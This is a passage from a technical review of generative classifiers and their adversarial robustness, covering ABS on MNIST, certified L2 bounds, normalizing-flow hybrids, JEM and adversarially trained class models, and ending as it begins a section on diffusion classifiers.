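Binary ABS uses the same ten autoencoders with the same weights, but rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the search starts. It also multiplies each class's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06, which the researchers chose to improve accuracy on the training labels, so it is slightly discriminative. Bayes' formula allows a classifier to add a constant to a class's log-likelihood to account for the prior, but not to multiply it by a constant.

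Rounding makes L-infinity attacks harder. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3, only pixels with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold of 0.5, and MNIST has few of those outside the blurred edges of the strokes. But an attacker who may change each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can turn any digit into any other by pushing pixels across the threshold, and no classifier that rounds its input this way can withstand that, however good its class models are.

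Under L2, rounding helps the attacker. To turn a black pixel white without rounding, the attacker has to raise its brightness from 0 to 1. With rounding, raising it to 0.5 is enough, because the classifier rounds it up to 1. Flipping 16 black pixels then requires an L2 distance of 2 instead of 4. To exploit this in their tests, Schott and colleagues took each successful attack on a rounding model and set every pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5, which made the change smaller without altering the model's classification.

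### A distance within which no attack can succeed

ABS scores an image by squared distance, so a small change to the image can change its scores only slightly. Schott and colleagues use this to calculate, for each image, an L2 distance within which no attack can succeed. The final formula in their paper adds a distance to a log-likelihood, so it cannot be right as printed. The result still follows from the same argument, using little more than the triangle inequality.

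Let $r$ be the distance from the image $x$ to the picture that the correct class's decoder draws of it, and let $d$ be the distance from $x$ to the closest picture that any rival decoder can draw. The attacker now adds a change $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$. The correct class can keep the code it already had, and its picture is then at most $r + \epsilon$ away from the altered image. No rival picture can be closer than $d - \epsilon$. If the prior terms of the classes are equal, the correct class therefore wins as long as $r + \epsilon < d - \epsilon$, or

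$$\epsilon < \frac{d - r}{2}.$$

Prior terms are usually not equal. In the worst case for the defender, the correct class needs an unusual code $z^*$ and pays the full penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z^*\rVert^2$, while the rival gets by with the most probable code of all, $z = 0$, and pays nothing. The correct class then wins if

$$\frac{(r+\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z^*\rVert^2 < \frac{(d-\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

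Multiplying out and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon < \frac{d-r}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2 \lVert z^*\rVert^2}{2(d+r)}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the argument guarantees nothing for that image.

Suppose that the correct decoder produces a 7 at a distance of 2 from the image, and that the closest rival picture, a 9, is at a distance of 3.6. With equal prior terms, the guaranteed distance is 0.8, because a change of that size could put both pictures 2.8 away from the altered image. Let $\sigma^2$ be 0.05 and let $\lVert z^*\rVert^2$ be 8, its average value under an eight-dimensional standard normal prior. The correction is then 0.05 × 8 / 11.2, or about 0.04, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.76.

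The guarantee is cautious, because it lets the attacker do two things at once that a single change usually cannot do. It assumes that the change moves the image directly away from the 7 and also directly towards the 9, which is possible only if the image lies on a straight line between the two pictures. If the pictures are a distance $D$ apart and both decoders keep their codes, the attacker has to reach the plane halfway between them, at a distance of

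$$\frac{d^2 - r^2}{2D}.$$

For $D = 4$ this is 8.96/8, or 1.12, compared with the guaranteed 0.8. Schott and colleagues note that using the same change for both classes might give a tighter bound.

In another respect the guarantee is too strong, because it depends on every search succeeding. If the search misses the rival decoder's best picture, the calculated $d$ is too large, and so is the guaranteed distance. The classifier also has to find a good code for the correct class after the attacker has altered the image. If it fails, it can choose the wrong label even when the alteration is well within the guaranteed distance. Schott and colleagues consider both failures unlikely because the space of codes is smooth and has only eight dimensions. Ten runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same average bound, so the search is consistent, but every run could have missed the same good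 picture. The result is therefore a well-supported estimate rather than a mathematical proof about the program that actually runs.

### How the researchers attacked it

An attacker can't simply run PGD on ABS, because ABS computes its score through a search rather than a fixed sequence of layers. Schott and colleagues instead estimated gradients numerically, changing one pixel at a time and recording how the output changed. For a 784-pixel digit, each gradient takes at least 784 classifications beyond the original, and each classification requires a full search through all ten decoders. They also used the Boundary Attack, which needed no adjustment, and tested whether adversarial examples generated for a substitute network fooled ABS.

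For L0 they devised the *Pointwise Attack*, which adds random black and white pixels to a digit until the classifier errs. It then goes through the changed pixels one by one, restoring each to its original value if the classifier still errs without that change. It stops when it can restore no more pixels. Every remaining change is then necessary for the error, though a different, smaller set of changes may exist.

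The *Latent Descent* attack is the one they designed specifically for ABS. It finds the wrong class that best explains the current image, takes the picture $\tilde{x}$ that this class's decoder draws, and moves the image 1% of the way towards it:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.99\,x_t + 0.01\,\tilde{x}.$$

The attack repeats this step until the label changes, then searches along the line back to the original digit for the smallest perturbation that still changes the label. If the target picture stayed the same, the image would be halfway to it after 69 steps.

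Two general-purpose attacks typically fooled ABS with smaller changes than Latent Descent, the attack tailored to it. Latent Descent found a typical L2 distance of 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.4 for DeepFool, which heads for the nearest decision boundary and was run with numerically estimated gradients. The gap was much larger against Binary ABS, where Latent Descent's typical distance was 2.6 and the smallest changes found across all the attacks had a typical length of 1.3.

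The example of the 7 and the 9 shows one reason. Latent Descent moves straight towards the rival picture and ignores the correct one. With the distances above and both pictures held fixed, it changes the label after moving about 1.29. An attacker who moves parallel to the line from the correct picture to the rival one needs only 1.12. That direction is also easy to compute. At the best code, a small change to the image affects a class's score only through the squared distance, so the gradient of the score is $(G_c(z) - x)/\sigma^2$, the scaled difference between the drawn picture and the image. Subtracting the gradient of the correct class from that of the rival leaves the difference between the two pictures, with the same scaling. The search for the best code in ABS makes the gradient awkward to compute with standard software, but an attacker who knows the method can approximate it well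 from two reconstructions.

### What the attacks found

The table gives Schott and colleagues' results for all attacks combined. The first figure in each cell is the median distance, at which the model's accuracy has fallen to 50%. The second is the robust accuracy within the limit given in the column heading. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

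| Model | Accuracy, no attack | L2, limit 1.5 | L-infinity, limit 0.3 | L0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CNN | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Binary CNN | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
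| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

ABS is clearly ahead under L2, where four out of five digits withstood every attack within a distance of 1.5, compared with about one in three for the adversarially trained network. Under L0, both versions of ABS are far ahead of everything else. Neither version loses accuracy on unaltered images, and the researchers report that the images that fool ABS often look ambiguous to people too.

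The nearest-neighbour classifier beats the adversarially trained network under both L2 and L0, although it has no defense of any kind. The bound $(d-r)/2$ also applies to it, where $r$ is the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class and $d$ is the distance to the nearest training image of a rival class. ABS works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier that can compare an image with every image its decoders can generate, not only with the training set. Much of ABS's L2 robustness may come from classifying by distance, with the learned decoders adding accuracy and a wider margin.

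Under L-infinity, the plain version of ABS fails. It keeps 8% of its accuracy at the limit of 0.3, less than the nearest-neighbour classifier. This too follows from the way it measures fit. If both pictures stay fixed, a change $\delta$ reduces the correct class's lead in squared distance by

$$2\,\delta \cdot (G_{\text{rival}} - G_{\text{correct}}).$$

Suppose that the 7 and the 9 in the example differ completely in 16 pixels and agree everywhere else, so they are still a distance of 4 apart. The correct class leads by 8.96. Changing one pixel can reduce the lead by at most 2, so an L0 attacker has to change at least five. An L-infinity attacker can change all 16 at once, so each pixel has to reduce the lead by only 0.56, which takes a change of 0.28. Squared distance limits the effect of any one pixel, but small changes that push in the same direction still add up.

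Binary ABS makes up for this weakness with rounding. Its median L-infinity distance of 0.44 is the best in the table and not far below the ceiling of about 0.5. At the limit of 0.3 it keeps 77% accuracy, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Schott and colleagues call this an artifact of the limit, since Mądry and colleagues trained their network for exactly 0.3, and at 0.35 Binary ABS would be well ahead. Adversarial training leaves fewer digits that a small change can flip, but its protection collapses soon after the distance it was trained for. The Binary CNN's 64% suggests that rounding accounts for much of Binary ABS's L-infinity result, more than the class models do.

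The claim to lead under all three distances thus rests on two different classifiers, ABS for L2 and Binary ABS for L-infinity. Going by the worst figure in each row, an attacker who can choose the distance for each image can leave ABS with at most 8% accuracy and Binary ABS with at most 39%, even using only the attacks that their own designers ran. The adversarially trained network would drop to 0% because of its weakness under L0. Binary ABS is the most robust of the three by this measure.

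The median adversarial distances for Binary ABS, 1.3 for L2 attacks and 36 pixels for L0 attacks, seem inconsistent. If the flipped pixels were all black or white, each would have to change by 0.5, and an L2 distance of 1.3 would allow six flips. Half of the digits would then have an adversarial example with six or fewer changed pixels. The figures can both be right if the L2 attacks mostly flipped grey pixels at the edges of strokes, which need much smaller changes. Otherwise, the L0 attacks missed many adversarial examples with fewer changed pixels. Schott and colleagues list L0 results only for the Pointwise Attack and random noise, so an L2 attack that happened to change few pixels would not have counted towards the L0 median.

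### Between the bound and the attacks

The guaranteed L2 distance averages 0.69 for ABS and 0.60 for Binary ABS. Both exceed the average of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed in 2017 for a network with 99% accuracy. Ignoring the prior terms, 0.69 means that the best picture from any other class is typically about 1.4 further from the image than the best picture from the correct class.

The attacks on ABS needed a median distance of 2.3, more than three times the average bound, though the ratio is only approximate because it compares a median with a mean. If the searches behind the bound found the best codes, the true robustness of ABS lies between these two figures. The bound alone does not show that ABS is more robust than adversarial training, because it is below 1.4, the distance at which attacks fool the network of Mądry and colleagues on half of the digits. Ranking ABS higher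 therefore assumes that the attacks on it were about as effective as those on the adversarially trained network, and the Boundary Attack had just shown that a single additional attack can lower a measured median distance substantially.

The bound is even weaker for L-infinity changes. Schott and colleagues calculated a median of 0.06, below the 0.08 at which attacks fool an undefended network.

### Caveats and the step beyond digits

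The researchers acknowledged most of these limits, including that ABS may have had an unfair advantage because attackers could not compute its gradients in the usual way, and that better attacks might exist. They invited others to test the trained model independently, and later attacks did test its robustness. Rauber, in *Analysis by Synthesis*, also published a complete reimplementation and the raw data behind the paper's accuracy curves. He believes the reimplementation is equivalent to the original but does not guarantee it.

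The method also scaled badly. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly, which left little accuracy to defend. *Adversarial training* started from a usable classifier on the same dataset. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that Binary ABS, the version that withstood L-infinity attacks, works only for greyscale images, and that the search is unlikely to be practical for datasets with many classes. On the usual version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ABS would have to compare each image with 8 million random pictures before its first optimization step.

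Schott and colleagues expected better generative models and training procedures to help. In 2020 Ju and Wagner tried to extend the approach to harder datasets with a model called E-ABS. The Berkeley thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification* describes obstacles to such an extension, including *out-of-domain reconstruction*, in which a powerful decoder can produce images unlike anything in its training data. For instance, a decoder trained only on 1s might learn to produce a passable 7.

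The bound shows that robustness depends on the gap between $d$ and $r$. The gap shrinks if a decoder is too weak to reproduce its own class well, which makes $r$ large, or so flexible that it also reproduces other classes well, which makes $d$ small. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues adjusted the code length until accuracy reached about 99%. This gave codes of eight numbers, which were a workable compromise. Photographs vary far more within each class, so their decoders need more flexibility, which raises the risk that the wrong class's decoder also fits the image.

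The thesis reports a method that reduces out-of-domain reconstructions. Combined with other extensions, it took robust generative classification from simple digits to what the thesis calls structured coloured images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet remained harder, and the thesis identifies the similarity measure as a further obstacle there. ABS compares images pixel by pixel, which suits pale strokes on a black background. But shifting a photograph of a striped cat sideways by a few pixels can greatly change the squared distance, even though the cat is the same. The thesis proposes a different similarity measure and reports that it significantly improves generative classifiers on complex images.

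However, changing the measure can break the guarantee for ABS, which relies on the triangle inequality for ordinary distance between pixels. Under another measure, a small change to the pixels may cause a large change in similarity, and the guarantee holds only if that change can be bounded. If the measure is itself a neural network, an attacker can also try to fool it, as with the encoder that ABS discards. The last part of the thesis returns to discriminative models, using them to help model images under added noise through randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers.

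## Normalizing flows and hybrid classifiers: adding a discriminative loss

ABS compares an image with decoded pictures pixel by pixel, which works for digits but fails on photographs. Researchers who work with normalizing flows use neither the decoders nor the search, and they argue that a generative classifier can handle natural images if its training also rewards correct labels. Most of a photograph's likelihood depends on features that all classes share, such as smooth surfaces and the way neighbouring pixels vary, so a model can fit photographs well and still confuse cats with dogs. A discriminative loss is meant to correct this. The strongest claim is that a single network can label photographs almost as accurately as an ordinary classifier and also give each one a density that identifies inputs on which the network shouldn't be trusted.

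### From an invertible network to a label

In a normalizing flow, the invertible network $f$ turns an image $x$ into a latent code $z$ with as many numbers as the image has. The codes follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard normal, and the *change-of-variables formula* then gives the exact density of the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

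The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ maps a small region of images onto a region of codes ten times as large, both regions must hold the same probability, so the density is ten times as high at the images as at their codes.

Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness $x$, and let $f(x) = (x - 0.5)/0.1$. A brightness of 0.6 gives the code $z = 1$, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Since $f$ stretches every interval tenfold, the density at 0.6 is $10 \times 0.242 = 2.42$.

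For CIFAR-10, computing the determinant of a general 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image would be far too slow. Flows therefore use layers with easy determinants, most often the *affine coupling layer*. It splits its input into halves $u_1$ and $u_2$, copies the first half, and scales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

$$v_1 = u_1, \qquad v_2 = s(u_1)\odot u_2 + t(u_1).$$

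Here $s$ and $t$ are the outputs of an ordinary neural network, and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. Since $v_1 = u_1$, we can compute $s$ and $t$ again from $v_1$ and recover $u_2 = (v_2 - t)/s$. The log-determinant is the sum of $\log s$ over the second half. For instance, if $u_2 = 2$, $s = 3$ and $t = -1$, the layer outputs 5, the inverse gives (5 + 1)/3 = 2, and the log-determinant is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged, so the flow mixes all the numbers before the next layer. A stack of such layers is still invertible, and the log-determinants add up.

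To turn the flow into a classifier, one gives each class $y$ its own normal distribution in latent space, with centre $\mu_y$ and unit variance. The class likelihood is then

$$\log p(x|y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2 + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right| + \text{const}.$$

The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' formula, and with equal priors the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. If the one-pixel flow has centres at −1 for class A and +1 for class B, the image with brightness 0.6 has a density of 0.54 under A and 3.99 under B, so the posterior for B is 88%.

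Expanding the squares shows what kind of classifier this is. The log-odds between two classes with equal priors are

$$\log\frac{p(A|x)}{p(B|x)} = (\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_B\rVert^2\right),$$

which is a linear function of the code. The last layer of an ordinary network makes the same kind of decision. Generative training therefore affects the label only through the features that it leads the network to learn.

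ABS can guarantee a distance because it measures fit in pixels. A flow measures fit in latent space, and $f$ may turn a tiny change to the image into a large change to the code. In the one-pixel example, a change of 0.1 moves the code from the centre of B to the boundary with A. But a flow computes its scores in one forward pass with exact gradients, so attackers can run standard attacks on it directly. A failed attack on a flow is therefore better evidence of robustness than a failed attack on ABS.

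### Weighing labels against likelihood

The combined loss has two terms and a weight:

$$L = -\log p(x) - \beta\,\log p(y|x).$$

With $\beta = 0$ the network only models images. As $\beta$ grows, classification accuracy matters more relative to the fit to the images, and in the limit it is all that matters. At $\beta = 1$ the two terms combine into $-\log p(x|y) - \log p(y)$, the usual loss for a generative classifier.

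*Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses a single standard normal distribution for all codes and puts a linear classifier on top. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) describes this kind of hybrid as a network in which every layer but the last is part of a flow, and notes that computing the joint density of image and label takes little more computation than an ordinary forward pass. Nalisnick's team put the weight on the image term instead, maximizing $\log p(y|x) + \lambda \log p(x)$, which gives the same trade-off with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. They found that scaling down the image term improved performance, and report accuracy similar to that of purely predictive models.

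Their hybrid can also reject an image whose density is below a threshold, in which case it outputs the overall class frequencies instead of a prediction. They propose setting the threshold slightly below the density of the least probable training image. This rule suits inputs that look nothing like the training data, but it is a weak defense against an attacker, who only has to keep the altered image at least as probable as that training image.

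Nalisnick and colleagues also suggest why a smaller $\lambda$ might make the classifier more robust. The likelihood contains $\log|\det \partial f/\partial x|$, so maximizing it favors networks that stretch their input, which magnifies small changes. A smaller $\lambda$ scales down that term, which works like a penalty on large derivatives. This argument implies that more generative training should make a flow easier to fool.

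### The information bottleneck

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, derived a similar loss from information theory. The information bottleneck principle looks for a code $Z$ that contains as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the image $X$. It minimizes

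$$I(X,Z) - \beta\, I(Y,Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about the other.

An image can be recovered exactly from the code a flow gives it, which makes $I(X,Z)$ infinite. Ardizzone's team therefore added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image and measured how much information the resulting code contains about the original image. The more the network amplifies the noise, the less information the code contains. As the noise shrinks, $I(X,Z)$ becomes the ordinary loss $-\log p(x)$ plus a huge constant, which they drop because it does not depend on the network. The second term becomes the label loss, and the result is the combined loss above with one normal distribution per class.

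The same determinant can thus be interpreted in two opposite ways. Nalisnick's team see it as rewarding a network for sensitivity, while in the bottleneck derivation it can be read as discarding irrelevant detail, which people usually associate with robustness. Either interpretation could be right, depending on whether the network amplifies changes in directions that affect the label.

The derivation explains why training on likelihood alone produces such a poor classifier. At $\beta = 1$ the loss pulls each code towards the centre of its own class, but nothing pushes it away from the other centres. The centres tend to collapse together, and the flow ends up modelling images in general. The label also has little effect on the loss, because it carries only a few bits of information and the image takes thousands to describe. A larger $\beta$ pushes codes away from the wrong centres.

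Ardizzone and colleagues report the weight as $\gamma = \beta/D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. At $\gamma = 1$, one nat of label loss counts as much as 3,072 nats of image loss. Compared with plain class likelihood, this setting raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38% to 90% but increased the image loss by 0.44 bits per dimension, or about 1,350 bits per image. It also gave better calibrated probabilities than either extreme. Ardizzone and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

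Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied the method to ImageNet. They modelled their flow on ResNet-50, a standard image network, replacing each of its blocks with a coupling layer. The flow needs about twice the computation of ResNet-50. They trained versions that differed only in the label weight. They call this weight $\beta$ but rescale it, so a weight of 1 in their paper does not cause the collapse described above.

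| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | |
| Flow, class likelihood only (Ardizzone and colleagues) | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| The same, with class centres held apart | 60.0% | 4.83 |
| Information-bottleneck flow, $\gamma = 1$ | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| The same flow, label loss only | 91.3% | 17.27 |
| Ordinary ResNet of matching design | 93.5% | none |
| JEM (Grathwohl and colleagues) | 92.9% | not computable |
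| **ImageNet** (Mackowiak and colleagues) | | |
| Flow, no label loss | none | 2.59 |
| Label weight 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| Label weight 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 |
| Label weight 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 |
| Label weight 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| Label loss only | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | none |

The result of 67.3% at 4.34 bits is for ImageNet, but Zimmermann and colleagues list it among results for CIFAR-10. It looks poor there because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, while ImageNet has a thousand.

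In both experiments, accuracy rises as the fit to the images gets worse. The most accurate flows hardly model the images. Giving all 256 brightness levels equal probability would score 8 bits per dimension, and every ImageNet flow with a label weight of 4 or more scores worse than that. Only the models with low weights therefore provide evidence about generative classification, and they are six to ten percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50.

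The trade-off reflects what these particular networks can represent and how their losses divide that capacity, and it is not inevitable. A perfect model of every $p(x|y)$ would also give the best possible labels, since Bayes' formula is exact. The diffusion model of Zimmermann and colleagues beats every CIFAR-10 flow in the table on both measures.

In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) made the latent space more flexible. Their model, ProtoFlow, has several normal distributions for each class instead of one, so that different kinds of bird, for example, can have separate centres. They start from a strong flow, train it mainly on the label loss and penalize overlap between the components of a class. They claim the best joint results in prediction and image modelling, although their main aim is to explain decisions by generating images from each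 component.

Generated images also show what the class models have learned. When Ardizzone and colleagues sampled images from their frog class, they got only textures and concluded that the classifier recognized frogs by texture alone. On ImageNet, Mackowiak and colleagues found that with low label weights, the flow's final features responded mostly to a region about 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. They suggest that local detail matters more than distant structure for fitting the likelihood. These findings are evidence against the hope that a class model has to account for the wheels and windows of a bus. An attacker may need to change only an image's texture if the model represents the class mainly that way.

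### The ImageNet flow under attack

Mackowiak and colleagues attacked 200 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{y\neq t} l_y - l_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the target label and $l_y$ is the log-likelihood of the image under class $y$. The first term keeps the change small in L2 distance. The second pushes the target class ahead of every other class until it leads by $\kappa$ nats. Working with differences in log-likelihood avoids vanishing gradients.

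The flow can also flag an image whose likelihood is unusually low or high compared with the training images. A second version of the attack therefore adds a penalty, with weight $d$, for any difference between the altered image's log-likelihood and the training-set median. The table gives the results for $\kappa = 0.01$, where the target only has to rank first by a small margin. The average change is per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The detection score is the probability that an attacked image looks more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 50% is chance.

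| Label weight | Change, standard attack | Change, evading detection ($d = 1000$) | Detection, standard attack | Detection, evading attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 92% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 77% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 65% | 38% |
| Label loss only | 0.007 | 0.009 | 56% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | none | none | none |

More generative flows took larger changes to fool. Fooling the flow with a weight of 1 took twice the change that fooling ResNet-50 did, and nearly four times as much when the attack also had to evade detection. The invertible architecture cannot explain this, because the same architecture trained only on labels was slightly easier to fool than ResNet-50. The results are also evidence against the concern that likelihood training makes a flow more sensitive, at least for this architecture.

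The protection is still modest. Every standard attack succeeded, as did at least 98% of the attacks that evaded detection. The typical L2 distance on ImageNet was about twice that for an undefended network, but Mackowiak's team say people can hardly see the changes at this setting. ABS also roughly doubled the distance on MNIST, where the changes were often large enough to make the digit look ambiguous. Mackowiak's team say they were not proposing a competitive defense, and they compared their flows only with an undefended network.

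The factor of two may also be too high. The attack required the target class to lead by only 0.01 nats, but the attacked flow was 100% confident in the wrong label, compared with 67% for ResNet-50. The target class must lead by exactly 0.01 nats somewhere on the straight line between the original image and the altered one, and stopping there would meet the same requirement with a smaller change. The attack on the flow therefore stopped before it found the smallest change. How much smaller that change would be depends on how steeply the log-likelihoods vary along the line, which we can't determine from the averages.

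The high confidence is itself a problem, because one hope for generative classifiers was that they would be unsure about images that fit no class well. The log-odds in a flow are linear in the code, so they keep growing as the code moves away from all the centres in the right direction. Mackowiak and colleagues observed this in their attacks, where the most confident errors lay far outside the region of ordinary images. The likelihood can reveal such images even though the posterior does not. When the attack maximized confidence, the average change rose to 0.18 and detection was nearly perfect.

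Attacks that evaded detection lowered the contrast of the whole image. Flows assign unnaturally high likelihoods to low-contrast images, which offsets the drop caused by the adversarial noise. The total likelihood then looks typical, so a test based on that number alone can miss the attack.

The flows did no better on images with ordinary damage such as blur, snow or compression. With a label weight of 1, the flow made more errors on these images than ResNet-50 did, though its predictions were less certain.

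### JEM: a density inside an ordinary classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, avoided the restrictions of invertible networks. An ordinary classifier outputs one score $f_y(x)$ for each class and applies a softmax. Their model, JEM, treats the same scores as unnormalized log-probabilities of image and label together:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = \log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)} - \log Z.$$

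The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one over all possible images and labels. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the usual softmax, so any classifier of this kind already defines a density for images.

Ordinary training leaves that density arbitrary, because class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. An image with scores of 6 and 4 has an 88% probability of belonging to the first of two classes, and so does an image with scores of 16 and 14. But in JEM the second image is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first. JEM uses the overall level of the scores to learn which images are likely.

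Nobody can compute $Z$, since it is an integral over all images, so JEM has no score in bits per dimension. Training needs only the gradient. Write $S(x)$ for the logarithm of the sum in the formula. To raise $\log p(x)$, the training raises $S$ for real images and lowers it for images $\hat{x}$ drawn from the model itself:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \log p(y|x) + S(x) - S(\hat{x}).$$

To draw $\hat{x}$, JEM starts from random noise or from a stored earlier sample and takes 20 small steps that increase $S$, adding a little noise at each step. Early in training the samples are unrealistic, and lowering $S$ on them trains the model to assign such images low probability.

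This brought JEM to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary network of the same design. Splitting the joint probability into $p(x|y)\,p(y)$ instead of $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ reduced accuracy to 30.1%. The two versions are mathematically equal, but training on $p(x|y)$ makes the label depend on the approximate sampler, while training on $p(y|x)$ fits the label probabilities exactly. Training is slow and unstable. Grathwohl's team say their models regularly diverged, so they had to restart training with other settings.

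They also proposed a test-time defense in which JEM takes a few sampling steps from an image before classifying it. This moves the image towards a more probable one nearby, which may undo the attack. They tested 0, 1 and 10 sampling steps on 300 CIFAR-10 images under L2 and L-infinity attacks. PGD had 40 steps and 20 random restarts, and the attacker could follow the gradient through the sampling steps, averaged over five random runs. They also ran the gradient-free Boundary and Pointwise Attacks. Neither outperformed PGD, which would have been a sign of gradient masking.

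JEM was considerably more robust than the ordinary network even without sampling steps, and more steps helped further. At many distances, though, it was less robust than adversarially trained networks. That comparison favoured the adversarially trained networks, because each was tested against the kind of attack it was trained on, while the same JEM model faced both kinds. The tests used 300 images, which leaves a margin of error of almost six percentage points around an accuracy of 50%. Attacking versions with more than ten sampling steps took more computation than the researchers had available. JEM's gains from extra steps deserve some suspicion, because those steps also make it harder to attack thoroughly.

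In another test, Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed it until each classifier assigned more than 90% probability to the class "car". The result still looked like unstructured noise for the ordinary network, but recognizable parts of cars appeared for JEM, as one would expect if its scores depended on what cars look like.

### Adversarially trained class models

JEM's training already resembles adversarial training, as its designers point out. Both follow the gradient to find images that produce a high score, then adjust the network so that those images no longer do. Adversarial training starts from a real image and stays within a small distance of it, while JEM starts from noise or old samples and has no such limit.

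*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) explicitly combined the two ideas in a classifier with a separate network for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Network $k$ learns to output a high score $d_k$ for unaltered images of class $k$ and a low score for images of the other classes, even after an attacker has altered those images to raise the score. Yin interprets $d_k(x)$ as an unnormalized $\log p(x|k)$ and picks the class with the highest $d_k(x) + c_k$, where the constant $c_k$ accounts for the unknown normalization. The learned constants were tiny and changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

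With no attack, the class models reached 88.12% accuracy, compared with 90.83% for an adversarially trained discriminative network of similar total size. When attackers could change each image by an L2 distance of 0.5, the class models were 72.27% accurate and the discriminative network 70.17%. The gap widened at larger distances, even though Yin trained the class models against smaller changes, 0.3 instead of 0.5, which would normally make them weaker there. He conjectures that modelling each class leads to more meaningful features, and the images generated from his class models did resemble the training data more closely.

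The comparison depends on how strong the attack was. Yin used one that others had designed for this kind of classifier. For each wrong class, it looks for the permitted change that most increases that class's score, then takes the best of the nine results. It does not try to lower the right class's score. The Latent Descent attack on ABS had the same omission, and general-purpose attacks were more effective. The omission could matter more here, because training on altered images of other classes does nothing to keep the right class's score high under attack. Yin points out this weakness and proposes also training each network on altered images of its own class. An attack on the difference between the two scores might therefore reduce the 72.27%, and a drop of about two points would erase the lead. Yin also chose when to stop training by looking at test-set results, which is common in this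 field but makes the figures look better than they should.

Even if the lead is real, adversarial training probably provides most of the robustness. Yin's loss contains no likelihood term. Without the adversarial alterations, it would train ten ordinary networks to distinguish one class from the rest, and there would be no reason to expect them to resist attacks or generate images. The "generative" property also comes from adversarial training, as it partly does in JEM.

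The ImageNet flows come closest to isolating the generative part, since they had no adversarial training and differed only in the label weight. In the attacks tabulated above, fooling the flow with a label weight of 1 took a change more than twice as large as fooling the flow trained only on labels, and more than three times as large when the attack also had to evade detection, but nearly every attack still succeeded. A better fit to the images does not reliably help either, because the diffusion model of Zimmermann and colleagues fits CIFAR-10 better than the flows and still lost all its accuracy under attack. Measuring what class models add to adversarial training would require training both kinds of classifier with the same network, permitted changes and number of training steps, and attacking the difference in scores in both. Yin's two classifiers differed in architecture, in the size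 of the training changes and in their losses.

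## Diffusion classifiers: the case that denoising models are robust

Advocates of diffusion classifiers argue that normalizing flows and hybrid classifiers gave weak results because the models were too weak, not because the idea was wrong. A class model can protect against an attacker only if it gives sensible likelihoods to altered images. A diffusion model trains on images with every amount of added noise, so it has to learn about damaged images as well as clean ones. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a classifier from such a model and reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. However, the classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues is also a diffusion model, and it lost all its accuracy under attack.

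### Learning to remove noise

Training takes a real image $x$, picks one of, say, 1,000 noise levels $t$ at random, and mixes the image with normally distributed noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon.$$

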